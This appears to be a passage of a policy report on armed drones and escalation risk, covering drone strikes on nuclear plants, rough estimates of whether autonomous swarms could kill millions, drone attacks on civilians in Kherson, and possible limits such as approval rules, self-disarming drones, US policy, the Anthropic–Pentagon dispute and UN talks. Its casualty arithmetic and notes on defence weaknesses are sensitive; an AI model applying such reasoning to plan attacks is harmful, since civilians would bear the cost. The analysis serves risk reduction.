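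Drones have also hit nuclear plants outside Ukraine. On 17 May 2026 a drone hit a generator at the Barakah plant in the United Arab Emirates, and one of the plant's four reactors had to rely on emergency diesel power. The Emirati government blamed pro-Iranian militants in Iraq, according to Space War's *UAE nuclear plant attack "serious compromise of nuclear safety"*. Defenders had shot down two other drones in the same attack. An IAEA mission later praised the staff for restoring outside power quickly, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA says Barakah drone-strike response was effective* (2026). In September a drone struck a cooling tower at Russia's Kursk plant. It caused no fire and the reactor kept operating, according to The Straits Times' *Drone hit cooling tower on Thursday at Russian Kursk nuclear plant* (2026).

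These cases suggest that a single small drone is unlikely to cause a major radioactive release. A long power cut is more worrying, especially if further attacks destroy the generators or keep fuel from reaching them. Even a severe accident would probably cause large-scale harm rather than catastrophe. Most estimates of eventual deaths from the Chernobyl accident are in the thousands or tens of thousands.

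A release of radiation could still widen a war if the wind carried it into another country. That country's government would want to know who had sent the drone, and the IAEA might not tell them. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, says it reports only what it can verify, and it has not blamed either side for any attack on a Ukrainian plant.

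## Whether drones could kill on a catastrophic scale

Drones might also kill millions of people directly if someone launched enough of them. Some researchers think autonomy could make this possible.

### Why some call drones weapons of mass destruction

In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, released *Slaughterbots*, a film about tiny drones that use facial recognition to find their victims. The film had more than 70 million views by the end of 2018. Its creator, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said autonomous weapons become weapons of mass destruction "automatically because you can launch as many as you want". *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (Kallenborn, 2020) examines whether he is right.

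The argument is that drones could let a much smaller group carry out a mass killing if software chose the victims. Somebody has to aim each rifle or ordinary FPV drone, so a government that wants to kill a great many people with them must find many others willing to take part. In Rwanda in 1994, killers with mostly simple weapons murdered at least half a million people in about 100 days, but the organisers relied on a very large number of participants. With software choosing the victims, the death toll would depend mainly on how many drones the attackers had.

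Kallenborn concludes that drones qualify as weapons of mass destruction only in armed swarms that move and choose targets by themselves. Such a swarm could be large enough to exceed any death toll chosen as the threshold, and its software could not reliably distinguish soldiers from civilians. He accepts that drones are less lethal than traditional weapons of mass destruction and that they kill by ordinary means. He had no casualty figures because nobody was known to have used a true swarm in combat.

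A weapon can carry this label without causing a catastrophe. Kallenborn cites a study that found 20 definitions of the term within the American government alone. Chemical weapons, which most of those definitions include, killed about 90,000 people in the First World War. Some writers also set the threshold for catastrophe much higher than a million deaths. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses the word for events that affect about a tenth of the world's population, or roughly 800 million people.

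Choussat (2026) argues that the technology is closer than its slow progress in Ukraine suggests. Unlike a military drone, a drone that attacks civilians indiscriminately does not have to avoid friendly troops, see through camouflage or damage armoured vehicles. If he is right, the errors that make commanders distrust autonomous drones would not stop someone who didn't care whom the drones killed.

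### What the war in Ukraine implies

The number of deaths is the product of three factors:

*D* = *N* × *a* × *k*

Here *N* is the number of drones launched, *a* the share that arrive and *k* the average number of people each arriving drone kills.

Neither Ukraine nor Russia publishes how many drones its army uses. Ukraine built nearly five million in 2025, and Russia's reported one-day total of 8,836 one-way drones would come to 3.2 million over a year at the same rate. Eight million a year is therefore a reasonable estimate for both armies together.

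UN monitors recorded 64 civilian deaths from short-range drones in Ukraine in May 2026 (United Nations in Ukraine, *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict — May 2026*, 2026), 89 in June (UN News, *‘Hunted’ by drones*, 2026) and 68 in October (UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine, *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict — October 2026*, 2026). The average for these three months is 74 deaths, which would be nearly 900 a year. The true number is probably higher, because the monitors include only deaths they can verify.

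Pilots aim most drones at soldiers and their equipment, and there is no reliable public count of the soldiers they kill. Choussat attributes 80 per cent of casualties to drones but gives no source, and casualties include the wounded. As a high guess, suppose that 200,000 soldiers on both sides die in a year and that drones kill 80 per cent of them. If a quarter of the drones arrive, each arrival kills an average of 0.08 people:

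8,000,000 × 0.25 × 0.08 = 160,000

That is about a sixth of one million, the minimum for deaths in the millions. Drones have been much less deadly in attacks on places where civilians live, according to the available figures. Ukrinform's *Since beginning of October, Russian troops have attacked Kherson region from drones* gives the regional governor's count of about 4,200 drone attacks in September and early October, apparently of 2024. They killed 14 people and injured 209.

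| Case | Drones or attacks | Deaths | Number needed for a million deaths | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kherson region, several weeks | 4,200 | 14 | 300 million | Ukrinform |
| Iranian drones and missiles against the United Arab Emirates | 2,662 | 13 | 205 million | Aletihad |
| Both armies in Ukraine, one year | 8 million | 160,000 (high guess) | 50 million | Calculation above |
| Three-quarters arrive and each kills one person | — | — | 1.3 million | Illustration |

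Even if everyone injured in those Kherson attacks had died, killing a million people at that rate would take about 19 million attacks. Critch and Tsimerman imagine fleets of tens of millions of drones, several times as many as both armies in Ukraine use in a year.

The illustration in the bottom row gives the best reason to take Russell's argument seriously. It needs only about a quarter of the drones that Ukraine built in 2025, so the number of drones is no longer the main obstacle. The argument now depends on whether *a* and *k* could ever get as high in a real attack as the illustration assumes.

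Drones could also kill a million people in a much larger war between armies. At the guessed rate, they would kill that many in about a year in a war with six times as many deaths as the one in Ukraine. But artillery killed millions in the world wars, so the size of the war would matter more than the choice of weapon.

### What would have to change

The first practical difficulty is range, because most FPV drones fly only 15 to 25 km and few large cities are that close to a hostile army. Choussat says an FPV drone carrying explosives usually flies for only about 15 minutes, which leaves little time to search for people. A bigger explosive might kill more people but would shorten the flight. Trucks can carry hidden drones closer to their targets, as they did in Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, but this method suits an attack on a few dozen bombers far better than one on a million people.

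Long-range drones can reach distant cities but cost much more. Russian missiles and long-range drones together killed 177 civilians in October, according to the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine. Suppose drones caused all those deaths and Russia launched 6,421 of them that month, as it did in November. Killing a million people at that rate would take 36 million drones and cost about $1.3 trillion at $35,000 each. Russia would kill more people per drone if it aimed only at crowds, but it would probably still need many times its present production to kill a million.

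People would also take shelter. The first drones might find crowds in the street, but *k* would fall once people were indoors. Choussat doubts that buildings would protect people for long, because some drones can already navigate indoors. Those drones typically cost tens of thousands of dollars, though he expects much cheaper versions within years. He also thinks many people would die after the attack if survivors could not safely fetch food or reach a doctor.

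His case against existing defences is stronger. Jamming the control link doesn't stop a drone that flies without a pilot, radar has trouble picking out small drones among buildings, and shooting at them over a city endangers residents. But even a partial defence can make a large difference. If it cut the share of drones that arrive from 75 to 25 per cent, the attacker would need 4 million drones instead of 1.3 million, even if every arrival still killed someone.

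Launching so many drones would also take time. Even autonomous drones need people to store them, move them into position and prepare them. At Russia's rate of 8,836 a day, 1.3 million launches would take about five months. Long before they were finished, many people would have fled and other countries would have had time to intervene. To launch them all in one day, a government would need the capacity to launch about 150 times as many drones a day as Russia does, and preparations on that scale would be hard to hide.

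Finally, a government would have to order the killing. Choussat himself says most countries have no motive to build such weapons, and that the great powers would gain little from them. He worries more about weaker states that want a way to threaten strong ones without nuclear weapons. Kallenborn thinks drones would be a poor deterrent, because an enemy has many ways to stop them. Both could be right, since a government might build a large drone force because it overestimates how well drones deter. It would then be able to kill on a large scale if it later decided to.

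### Attacks on civilians in Kherson

People can already hunt civilians with drones that have no autonomy. Russian pilots across the Dnipro River from the Ukrainian city of Kherson have done this since July 2024, according to *They are hunting us*, a report by the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine. The commission, which the UN Human Rights Council set up to investigate abuses in the war, interviewed more than 90 residents and identified the locations in over 120 published videos.

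The pilots dropped explosives from some commercial drones and used others that exploded on impact. They attacked people on foot and in vehicles, including ambulances. The drones' cameras showed the pilots whom they were attacking, and Telegram channels linked to their units posted the footage along with threats of more attacks. By May 2025 the attacks had killed almost 150 civilians in Kherson and 16 other places, according to official sources.

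The Commission concluded that Russian forces had committed murder as a crime against humanity under an organisational policy, and that their main purpose was to spread terror. Ukrinform's *Russian drone strikes on civilians near frontline amount to crimes against humanity* reports that the Commission's later findings cover attacks along more than 300 km of the river. Russia does not recognise the Commission and denies deliberately targeting civilians, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russian drones hunted Ukrainian civilians with cameras, then struck*. It has also accused Ukraine of drone attacks on civilians in the region, but the Commission could not confirm this because Russia did not cooperate.

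The death toll is tiny compared with a million, but it understates the effect, because thousands of people fled when going outdoors became so dangerous. The Commission suspects that Russia meant to drive them out. A campaign of terror can therefore empty towns without killing most of their residents.

The attacks also cast doubt on the idea that human control protects civilians. Kallenborn argues that drones under human control are morally no different from other long-range weapons, because people can choose to fire only at military targets. The pilots in Kherson had that choice and fired at civilians anyway. Autonomy could still make such a campaign worse, since commanders would need fewer pilots willing to watch their victims die. It could also leave investigators with less evidence, because operators would have no footage to publish if their drones sent no video.

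But commanders can stop the attacks. In October 2026, a local ceasefire let aid workers reach the Russian-occupied town of Oleshky and hundreds of stranded people leave. UN monitors recorded no civilian casualties from attacks in the Kherson region during the ceasefire, although mines still caused some. The attacks resumed when the ceasefire ended, according to Euronews' *Russia resumes attacks on Ukraine's Kherson region after truce ends* (2026), and The Kyiv Independent's *Russian attacks kill 9, injure 19 across Ukraine over past day* (2026) reports that casualties then rose.

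### Deaths from cold, disease and hunger

Drones can also kill people far from any explosion by cutting off electricity, heat and water. Russia attacks Ukraine's energy system with hundreds of drones and missiles at a time. Last winter, when temperatures fell to −21°C, millions of people went without these services for long periods, according to *Russian authorities committed crimes against humanity through attacks on Ukraine's energy infrastructure* (United Nations in Ukraine, 2026). A man in Kyiv told the Commission of Inquiry that he tried to stay awake all night for fear of freezing to death.

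The Commission heard from 255 people who lived through that winter. It found that Russian commanders knew how much civilians depended on the heating plants they attacked. *Russia committed war crimes in Ukraine by attacking its energy grid* (Lederer, 2026) reports that power cuts left hospital patients without devices that kept them alive and older people without the lifts they needed to reach shelters. Ukraine has also attacked power supplies in Russia and occupied territory, but Russia gave the Commission no access to investigate the effects.

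There is no reliable total of the deaths these power cuts caused, but a rough calculation shows their possible scale. Suppose 10 million people lose reliable heat for three months. At a normal death rate of about 1.5 per cent a year, about 37,500 of them would die in that time anyway. The power cuts would kill another 3,750 if they raised the death rate by a tenth, and another 37,500 if they doubled it.

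Those deaths could outnumber the ones that weapons cause directly. Global Issues' *Ukraine* (2026) reports that weapons of all kinds have killed almost 18,000 civilians since February 2022. But even a doubled death rate would leave the total far below a million. To pass a million in one year, the death rate in a country of 30 million people would have to more than triple. Power cuts would probably have to shut down water supplies, food distribution and medical care across most of the country, and keep them shut down despite repairs, foreign aid and people leaving.

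Attacks on ports could spread the harm to countries outside the war. UN monitors counted at least six attacks on ships and ports in Ukraine's Odesa region in October 2024 (United Nations in Ukraine, *Protection of civilians in armed conflict*, 2024). Ukraine is a major grain exporter, so a long closure of its ports could raise food prices and worsen hunger in poor countries that import grain. The number of deaths would depend on other countries' harvests, stocks and aid. Hunger could plausibly kill more people than the drones, but killing millions would probably take a much wider disruption of trade than attacks on one country's ports would cause.

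### Armed groups and criminals

Armed groups have used drones for years. Kallenborn reports that the Islamic State group carried out more than 100 drone attacks in one month during the battle for Mosul, Iraq. In January 2018, 13 makeshift drones attacked two Russian bases in Syria. Russia said it had stopped them all. A rebel group claimed to have destroyed an air-defence launcher, but Kallenborn found no evidence of this.

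*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) lists 5 drone attacks by Mexican cartels in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023. It also cites reports that people linked to cartels joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn drone warfare, but the rise in attacks began before those reports, so training in Ukraine doesn't explain it. Even at the 2023 rate of 520 attacks a year, with ten deaths in each, the cartels' drones would kill 5,200 people a year.

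Kempkey and colleagues asked whether wars that don't pit great powers against each other are a much smaller source of catastrophic risk than wars that do. Their model for terrorism resembles the formula for drone deaths:

Expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity

They reviewed research and past cases to judge whether small wars, combined with better AI, would raise each factor. They stated their judgements on a scale used by British intelligence analysts, where "highly likely" means a chance of roughly 80 to 90 per cent.

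| What armed groups might gain | More attempts | More success | Greater severity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skills and weapons from war zones | Unlikely | Highly likely | Realistic possibility | Moderate |
| Help from AI in planning | Likely | Likely | Realistic possibility | Moderate |
| Help from AI in working with other groups | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility | Low |

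These judgements about the future cover only whether a factor would rise, not by how much. They also assume that armed groups will obtain capable AI. Kempkey and colleagues say that human skills, rather than AI, have so far spread from war zones. They regard coordinated drone swarms as the most concrete way this could change and make attacks more severe.

Whether drones could cause a catastrophe depends mostly on how many people a single attack could kill. Suppose a group's most destructive attack would kill 100 people. If training raises its chance of success from 10 to 20 per cent, expected deaths per attempt rise from 10 to 20, but the group is no closer to being able to kill a million people in one attack. An armed group would also struggle to buy, store and launch a million drones unnoticed, and many groups depend on local people who would turn against them after a massacre. Drones carrying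 chemical or biological agents could kill more people, but the main danger would then come from the agent.

A small group could do more damage by drawing powerful states into a war. Kempkey and colleagues model this risk by multiplying the rate of small wars by the share in which great powers take opposing sides, the chance that pressure to escalate follows, and the chance that efforts to calm the crisis fail. Suppose there are 10 small wars in a decade, great powers take opposing sides in a fifth of them, and half of those crises come under pressure to escalate. If efforts to calm them succeed 95 per cent of the time, the expected number of great-power wars is 0.05 per decade, and if the success rate falls to 90 per cent, that number doubles to 0.1.

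Kempkey and colleagues find little evidence that small wars matter much less than great-power rivalry, whether the concern is great-power war or terrorism. They did not estimate the risk from great-power rivalry, so they can't compare the two, and they recommend more research. The attack on Tower 22, which led to American air strikes in two countries, shows how a group's drone can draw a great power into a conflict.

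## Which rules and technical limits could lower the risk

A useful rule or technical limit prevents one of the ways a drone attack could lead to a wider war. Rivals must also be able to check that the other side is following it, unless following it benefits each side regardless of what the other does. An army at war will drop any limit that prevents too many of its strikes from succeeding.

### Limits on automatic fire

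An army could let its software shoot down incoming drones but require an officer's order before any weapon fires at the launch site. This would not slow its air defence. The enemy's software would detect no shots at its own launchers, so it would not be triggered to fire back unless its engineers had programmed it to treat the loss of a drone as an attack. However, some launchers would escape, because a truck travelling at 40 km/h gets about 670 metres away for every minute the officer takes to decide.

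A simple cap on the number of shots is easier to exploit. If a battery must stop after ten shots until an officer allows it to resume, an attacker can send ten decoys before the real attack. Caps therefore suit counter-attacks better than air defence.

Outsiders could hardly verify either rule, since an engineer can remove it with a software update. But an army benefits from limiting its own systems even if the enemy doesn't, because one side's limit is enough to stop an automatic exchange of attacks.

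Limiting the area and time in which a drone can search for its own target lowers the chance that it picks the wrong one. Suppose that a drone flies at 100 km/h over land with two civilian lorries per square kilometre, that its camera covers a strip 200 metres wide, and that its software mistakes one lorry in 100 for a military truck. In half an hour the drone passes 20 lorries and has an 18 per cent chance of making at least one such mistake. In three minutes it passes two, and the chance falls to 2 per cent.

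The time limit is more dependable than the area limit. A spoofer who shifts the drone's calculated position by 5 km also shifts the area in which it will attack, but a timer can run on the drone's own clock. However, a drone that searches a tenth of the ground finds only about a tenth of the targets, so commanders will accept a short time limit only where scouts have already narrowed the search.

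Testing can show how often software makes such mistakes, but testers need about 3,000 trials without an error to be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below one in 1,000. They would have to repeat at least part of this whenever engineers retrain the model, which Ukrainian companies do often. An enemy also looks for tricks that the testers didn't try, so having a team invent new decoys to fool the software is more useful than testing it on thousands more pictures of ordinary tanks. An army has its own reasons to pay for this, because software that mistakes a lorry for a tank may also mistake the army's own vehicles for the enemy's.

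### Making stray drones less dangerous

A drone that loses its way could disarm its warhead. Landmine rules adopted in 1996 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons offer a precedent. They require at least 90 per cent of anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days, and allow no more than one in 1,000 to still work after 120 days. Engineers can test a sample of mines against these limits more easily than they can test a weapon against a requirement such as "human control".

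A drone or cruise missile could disarm itself if it flies for much longer than planned or enters a country outside the war. The second condition is harder to get right. If a Russian missile disarmed itself whenever its satellite receiver placed it over Poland, Ukraine could protect its cities by broadcasting false signals that put the missile there. Russia would therefore need a second sensor, such as a camera that matches the ground to a map, to confirm the position before the missile disarmed.

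With that safeguard, a government whose drones stray by accident would lose very little by disarming them, so a refusal would be weak evidence that some of the flights are deliberate. Investigators could partly check compliance, because a disarmed warhead should come down unexploded. The falling wreck could still kill someone, but a crater like the one in Poland in July 2026 would be much less likely.

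Identifying friendly drones by radio could prevent other mistakes. Military aircraft carry transponders that reply to coded radio signals, and small drones could carry simple versions. But jamming can block the reply, and an enemy who captures a transponder may copy it. In 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado after the battery's crew treated the lack of a reply as proof that the aircraft was hostile. Crews should check again when they get no reply, if they have time.

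After each raid, Ukraine could give the Baltic states its drones' serial numbers and planned routes. Their governments might then identify a wreck in hours instead of nearly a week. This would not require a transponder on every drone, and sharing the routes afterwards would not warn Russia of the attack. Governments could also agree in advance on graded responses to incursions, so that ministers don't have to devise a response overnight.

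### American rules on autonomous weapons

Some limits apply to the decision to use force. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires an American president to end "hostilities" after 60 days unless Congress approves them. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that its operations in Libya did not count as hostilities, partly because American forces faced little risk of casualties. By that reasoning, a long drone campaign might never need a vote. Congress could close this gap by defining hostilities by the force Americans use, regardless of the risk to their troops. Anyone could check whether Congress had voted, but presidents would probably resist the change, and it would bind only the United States.

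The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack. A commander who sends a weapon to search a small area for tanks may have exercised enough judgment, depending on the circumstances.

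It also includes a version of the limits on area and time, requiring a weapon to finish its attack within the time and place its commander intended, or else stop or ask for new instructions. Weapons must undergo realistic testing. Before developing an autonomous weapon, its makers need approval from the Pentagon's heads of policy and research and from the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Senior officials review the weapon again before troops receive it.

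Many of the systems that matter most for escalation are exempt from the senior reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected;
- supervised defences that protect crewed bases, ships and vehicles, or deployed drones, by firing at objects rather than people;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment.

The directive doesn't cover cyber operations. The exemptions make sense if the aim is to stop machines from choosing people to kill, but less sense if the aim is to prevent automatic exchanges, because jamming and air defence are the functions armies most readily automate. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need.

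The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 left the directive in place but called for "aggressively identifying and eliminating bureaucratic barriers" to military AI, as quoted in Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. It also calls for AI agents to help with everything from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to striking it. Senior review is a bureaucratic barrier by design, and a defense secretary could weaken the directive without asking Congress because it is Pentagon policy, not law.

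### Anthropic's limits and the Pentagon's objections

The same month, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. The military was already using Anthropic's model Claude, but the company had kept terms that forbade lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the court's opinion at length, says Hegseth gave Anthropic three days in late February to drop those terms. Anthropic refused, and on 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk. Officials then ordered its removal from the department's systems within 180 days.

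Hiebert writes that Anthropic wanted to keep Claude out of fully autonomous weapons until it could ensure that the weapons would not hit civilians or friendly soldiers by mistake. Anthropic also argued that the government was punishing it for its views. According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for the purposes Anthropic had forbidden, but it would not let a supplier restrict lawful military operations.

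The government was more worried that a supplier might interfere during a war. In a memo, the Pentagon noted that Anthropic could change Claude's safeguards and the model itself, and cited an executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding and said it had no remote "kill switch". In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) supports the government, arguing that a company may decline military business but should not keep control over how the military uses a vital tool.

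Anthropic cited Claude's unreliability to justify keeping the model out of autonomous weapons. But at a hearing in May, one judge called AI "a fundamental black box", and two of the three judges suggested that its unpredictability helped to justify excluding the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

The courts have disagreed, partly because the Pentagon used two different laws. On 27 August a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing Anthropic for its criticism (Huamani, 2026), and set aside one designation. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority held that the law covers a supplier that can alter a product so that it stops working as the customer wants, even if the supplier's motives are good. It found that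 the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the law as aimed at deceptive sabotage, not at a company that openly enforces its own restrictions.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to rehear it.

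Whoever wins, a supplier's terms are a weak safeguard against escalation. The Pentagon signed a replacement deal with OpenAI on the day it blacklisted Anthropic. OpenAI's national security chief said the deal allows its models to run only in the cloud, so nobody can build them into a weapon. That does limit autonomous weapons, since a jammed drone can't reach a data centre, but software that proposes targets to officers can still run in one.

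### What Ukraine, Russia and China want

Ukraine wants international rules for AI in weapons but is also building weapons that those rules might restrict. In September 2025, President Zelensky told the UN General Assembly that the world needed such rules and that this was as urgent as preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Ukraine's support for a treaty can be sincere even if it refuses to stop building these weapons first, because it is under daily attack.

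Russia argues that the existing laws of war are enough. In 2023, a Russian diplomat quoted by Hiebert said that many delegations put human control first but that Russia's priorities were "somewhat different". Russia's V2U drone, which reportedly selects its own targets, is consistent with that position.

China's position is less clear. In 2018 it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but its definition included only weapons that nobody can stop once they have started, so a weapon with an off switch would fall outside the ban. Hiebert also cites Georgetown University researchers who studied thousands of Chinese military purchase requests and found prototypes meant to pilot combat vehicles and to identify and strike targets.

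### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2023 they asked a group of experts to draft the elements of an agreement, leaving open whether it would be binding. By September 2026 more than 70 states had accepted the group's draft as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). That month the group agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, which AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) describes as a first step towards treaty talks.

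The convention's review conference in Geneva then had to decide whether to begin those talks. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding treaty. Decisions require consensus among all 128 member states, so a single objection can block a proposal. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary rules, and that Russia raised procedural objections as well as its argument about existing law.

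On 21 November the conference gave the experts two more years to "elaborate" an agreement and postponed the decision on whether it will be binding. The Swiss ambassador who presided called this a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that there was no clear mandate to negotiate. Brazil's ambassador complained that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy" (Associated Press, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The new mandate commits states to drafting an agreement, but the countries that blocked a treaty this year can do so again in 2028.

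Votes on non-binding resolutions in the UN General Assembly show much wider support, because no country has a veto there. In the latest committee vote, in October 2026, 163 states supported the resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The full Assembly adopted the previous year's resolution in December 2025 by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025).

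Voluntary declarations have lost support too. More than 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed one at the 2024 summit on responsible military AI in Seoul. At the next summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries signed a declaration. The United States, China, Russia and Israel declined. Signatories can still share testing methods, but the rules are most needed in countries that didn't sign.

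Even a binding treaty on weapons that select their own targets would not cover most of the drones that have caused harm so far. People chose the targets for the Shaheds that hit the Gulf, the drones used to hunt civilians in Kherson, and the drones that struck bombers in Operation Spiderweb. The treaty would mostly address automatic exchanges of fire and mass killing by swarms.

Compliance would also be difficult to verify. From outside, a drone that lets a pilot choose the target looks the same as one that selects it automatically, and the same drone may do both. A software change could allow DevDroid's machine guns to fire automatically. Inspectors could check factories and test procedures, but armies would not want to show their targeting software to an enemy. A ban on weapons designed to attack people would be somewhat easier to enforce after an attack, because investigators could sometimes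 recover the software from wreckage, as they appear to have done in Zaporizhzhia.

### Hotlines and rules for close encounters

Rivals have often found it easier to agree on how their forces behave than on what weapons they own. After several collisions and near misses, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972. It requires ships to keep clear of each other and forbids mock attacks, and officers from both navies meet every year to discuss complaints. Compliance is easy to verify because each captain can see what the other ship does.

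The agreement defines military aircraft as "manned" and warships as vessels with crews, so it does not clearly protect drones. An updated version could forbid pilots from dumping fuel on a drone or flying into its path, as Russian pilots did over the Black Sea in 2023 before one of their jets hit the drone. It could also require naval drones to show lights, and require each side to report any drone it loses contact with. Both sides would benefit, since the Russian pilot could have died in the 2023 collision. Ukraine and Russia would not accept such rules while they are trying to sink each other's ships, but the United States could agree on them with Russia or China.

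Hotlines help after an incident. Washington and Moscow set up theirs in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly messages travelled between them. In May 2025 the Indian and Pakistani directors of military operations agreed their ceasefire by telephone. A hotline doesn't need verification and costs almost nothing, so even states at war can accept one.

A hotline call is too slow to stop an automatic exchange of fire that lasts five minutes, because someone has to notice the fighting, reach the right officer, find an interpreter and be believed. Software limits have to end the exchange, and the hotline can then help leaders agree that it was a mistake. An army that jams or hacks the enemy's communications should leave the channels between leaders alone, because it may soon need them.

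### Keeping drones away from nuclear forces

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government can check the other's command system, but each has a strong reason to keep the promise, since no leader wants a computer to start a nuclear war. The statement doesn't address the more likely problem of people deciding to launch because drones or hackers have blinded their radars.

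Broader support has been hard to get. In 2025 a UN committee approved a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The United Nations reports a vote of 118 to 9, with France, Israel, North Korea and Russia among the opponents. France had promised in 2022, along with Britain and the United States, to keep people in control of nuclear decisions, so a vote against the resolution doesn't mean that a government wants to hand over that control.

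A rule against attacking certain sites would address the problem more directly. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they exchange lists of them every January. The agreement covers reactors, enrichment plants and similar sites. It forbids attacks by any means, so it applies to drones. It does not cover missile bases or warning radars. Other rivals could include those in an agreement of their own, although a government would not reveal where it hides its mobile missiles.

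Satellites can photograph damage to a radar, so violations of a promise to spare it would be fairly easy to detect. Whether a country would make such a promise depends on what the site is used for. Ukraine would lose little by sparing the radar at Orsk, which faces Kazakhstan, but it would not promise to spare bombers that fire cruise missiles at its cities. Russia could make that promise easier by keeping some bombers at separate bases and using them only for nuclear missions. This would leave it fewer aircraft for its conventional war, so it would probably refuse while that war continues.

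Even without a formal agreement, the United States could tell its partners which sites it wants them to avoid and share some intelligence only if they comply. This would have less influence on a partner that builds its own drones.

### Limits that bind only those who comply

The common objection to these measures is that they restrain careful states while ruthless ones ignore them. The objection has some support. Armed groups don't sign treaties, and in 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland moved to leave the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines because they feared Russia, which had never joined.

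The objection applies most strongly to limits that make an army hit fewer targets and that nobody can verify, and much less to limits that help an army even when its enemy ignores them.

| Limit | Does it help if the enemy ignores it? | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Officer's approval for automatic counter-attacks | Yes, it can stop an exchange | Hardly |
| Testing against decoys | Yes, fewer wasted shots and mistakes | Only if the army shares results |
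| Disarming stray drones | Yes, fewer disputes with neighbours | Partly, from wreckage |
| Sparing nuclear warning radars | Yes, if it avoids a nuclear response | Mostly, from satellite images |
| Ban on drones that choose their own targets | Only through fewer mistakes | Hardly |
| Cap on the number of armed drones | No | Partly, by inspecting factories |

The limit in the bottom row would protect most directly against mass killing, since an attacker would need more than a million drones. It is also the limit that Ukraine and Russia are least likely to accept, because each builds millions of drones a year to fight the other. States at peace might accept a cap on stockpiles, but it would have to account for factories that can build new drones within months.

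Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons can argue that rules influence even states that break or reject them. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons banned blinding lasers in 1995, before armies had deployed them widely, and no army has adopted them as a standard weapon since. But blinding lasers would have been of little use in battle, so armies gave up little. Drones that can find their own targets under heavy jamming may be much more valuable.

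That value depends partly on the alternatives. In the earlier comparison under jamming, piloted drones did as well as autonomous ones once the enemy could cut only half the links. If better radios or fibre-optic cable kept half of an army's links working, it could keep its pilots without scoring fewer hits. Governments that want people to stay in control could therefore pay for better links now, without waiting for an agreement in 2028.
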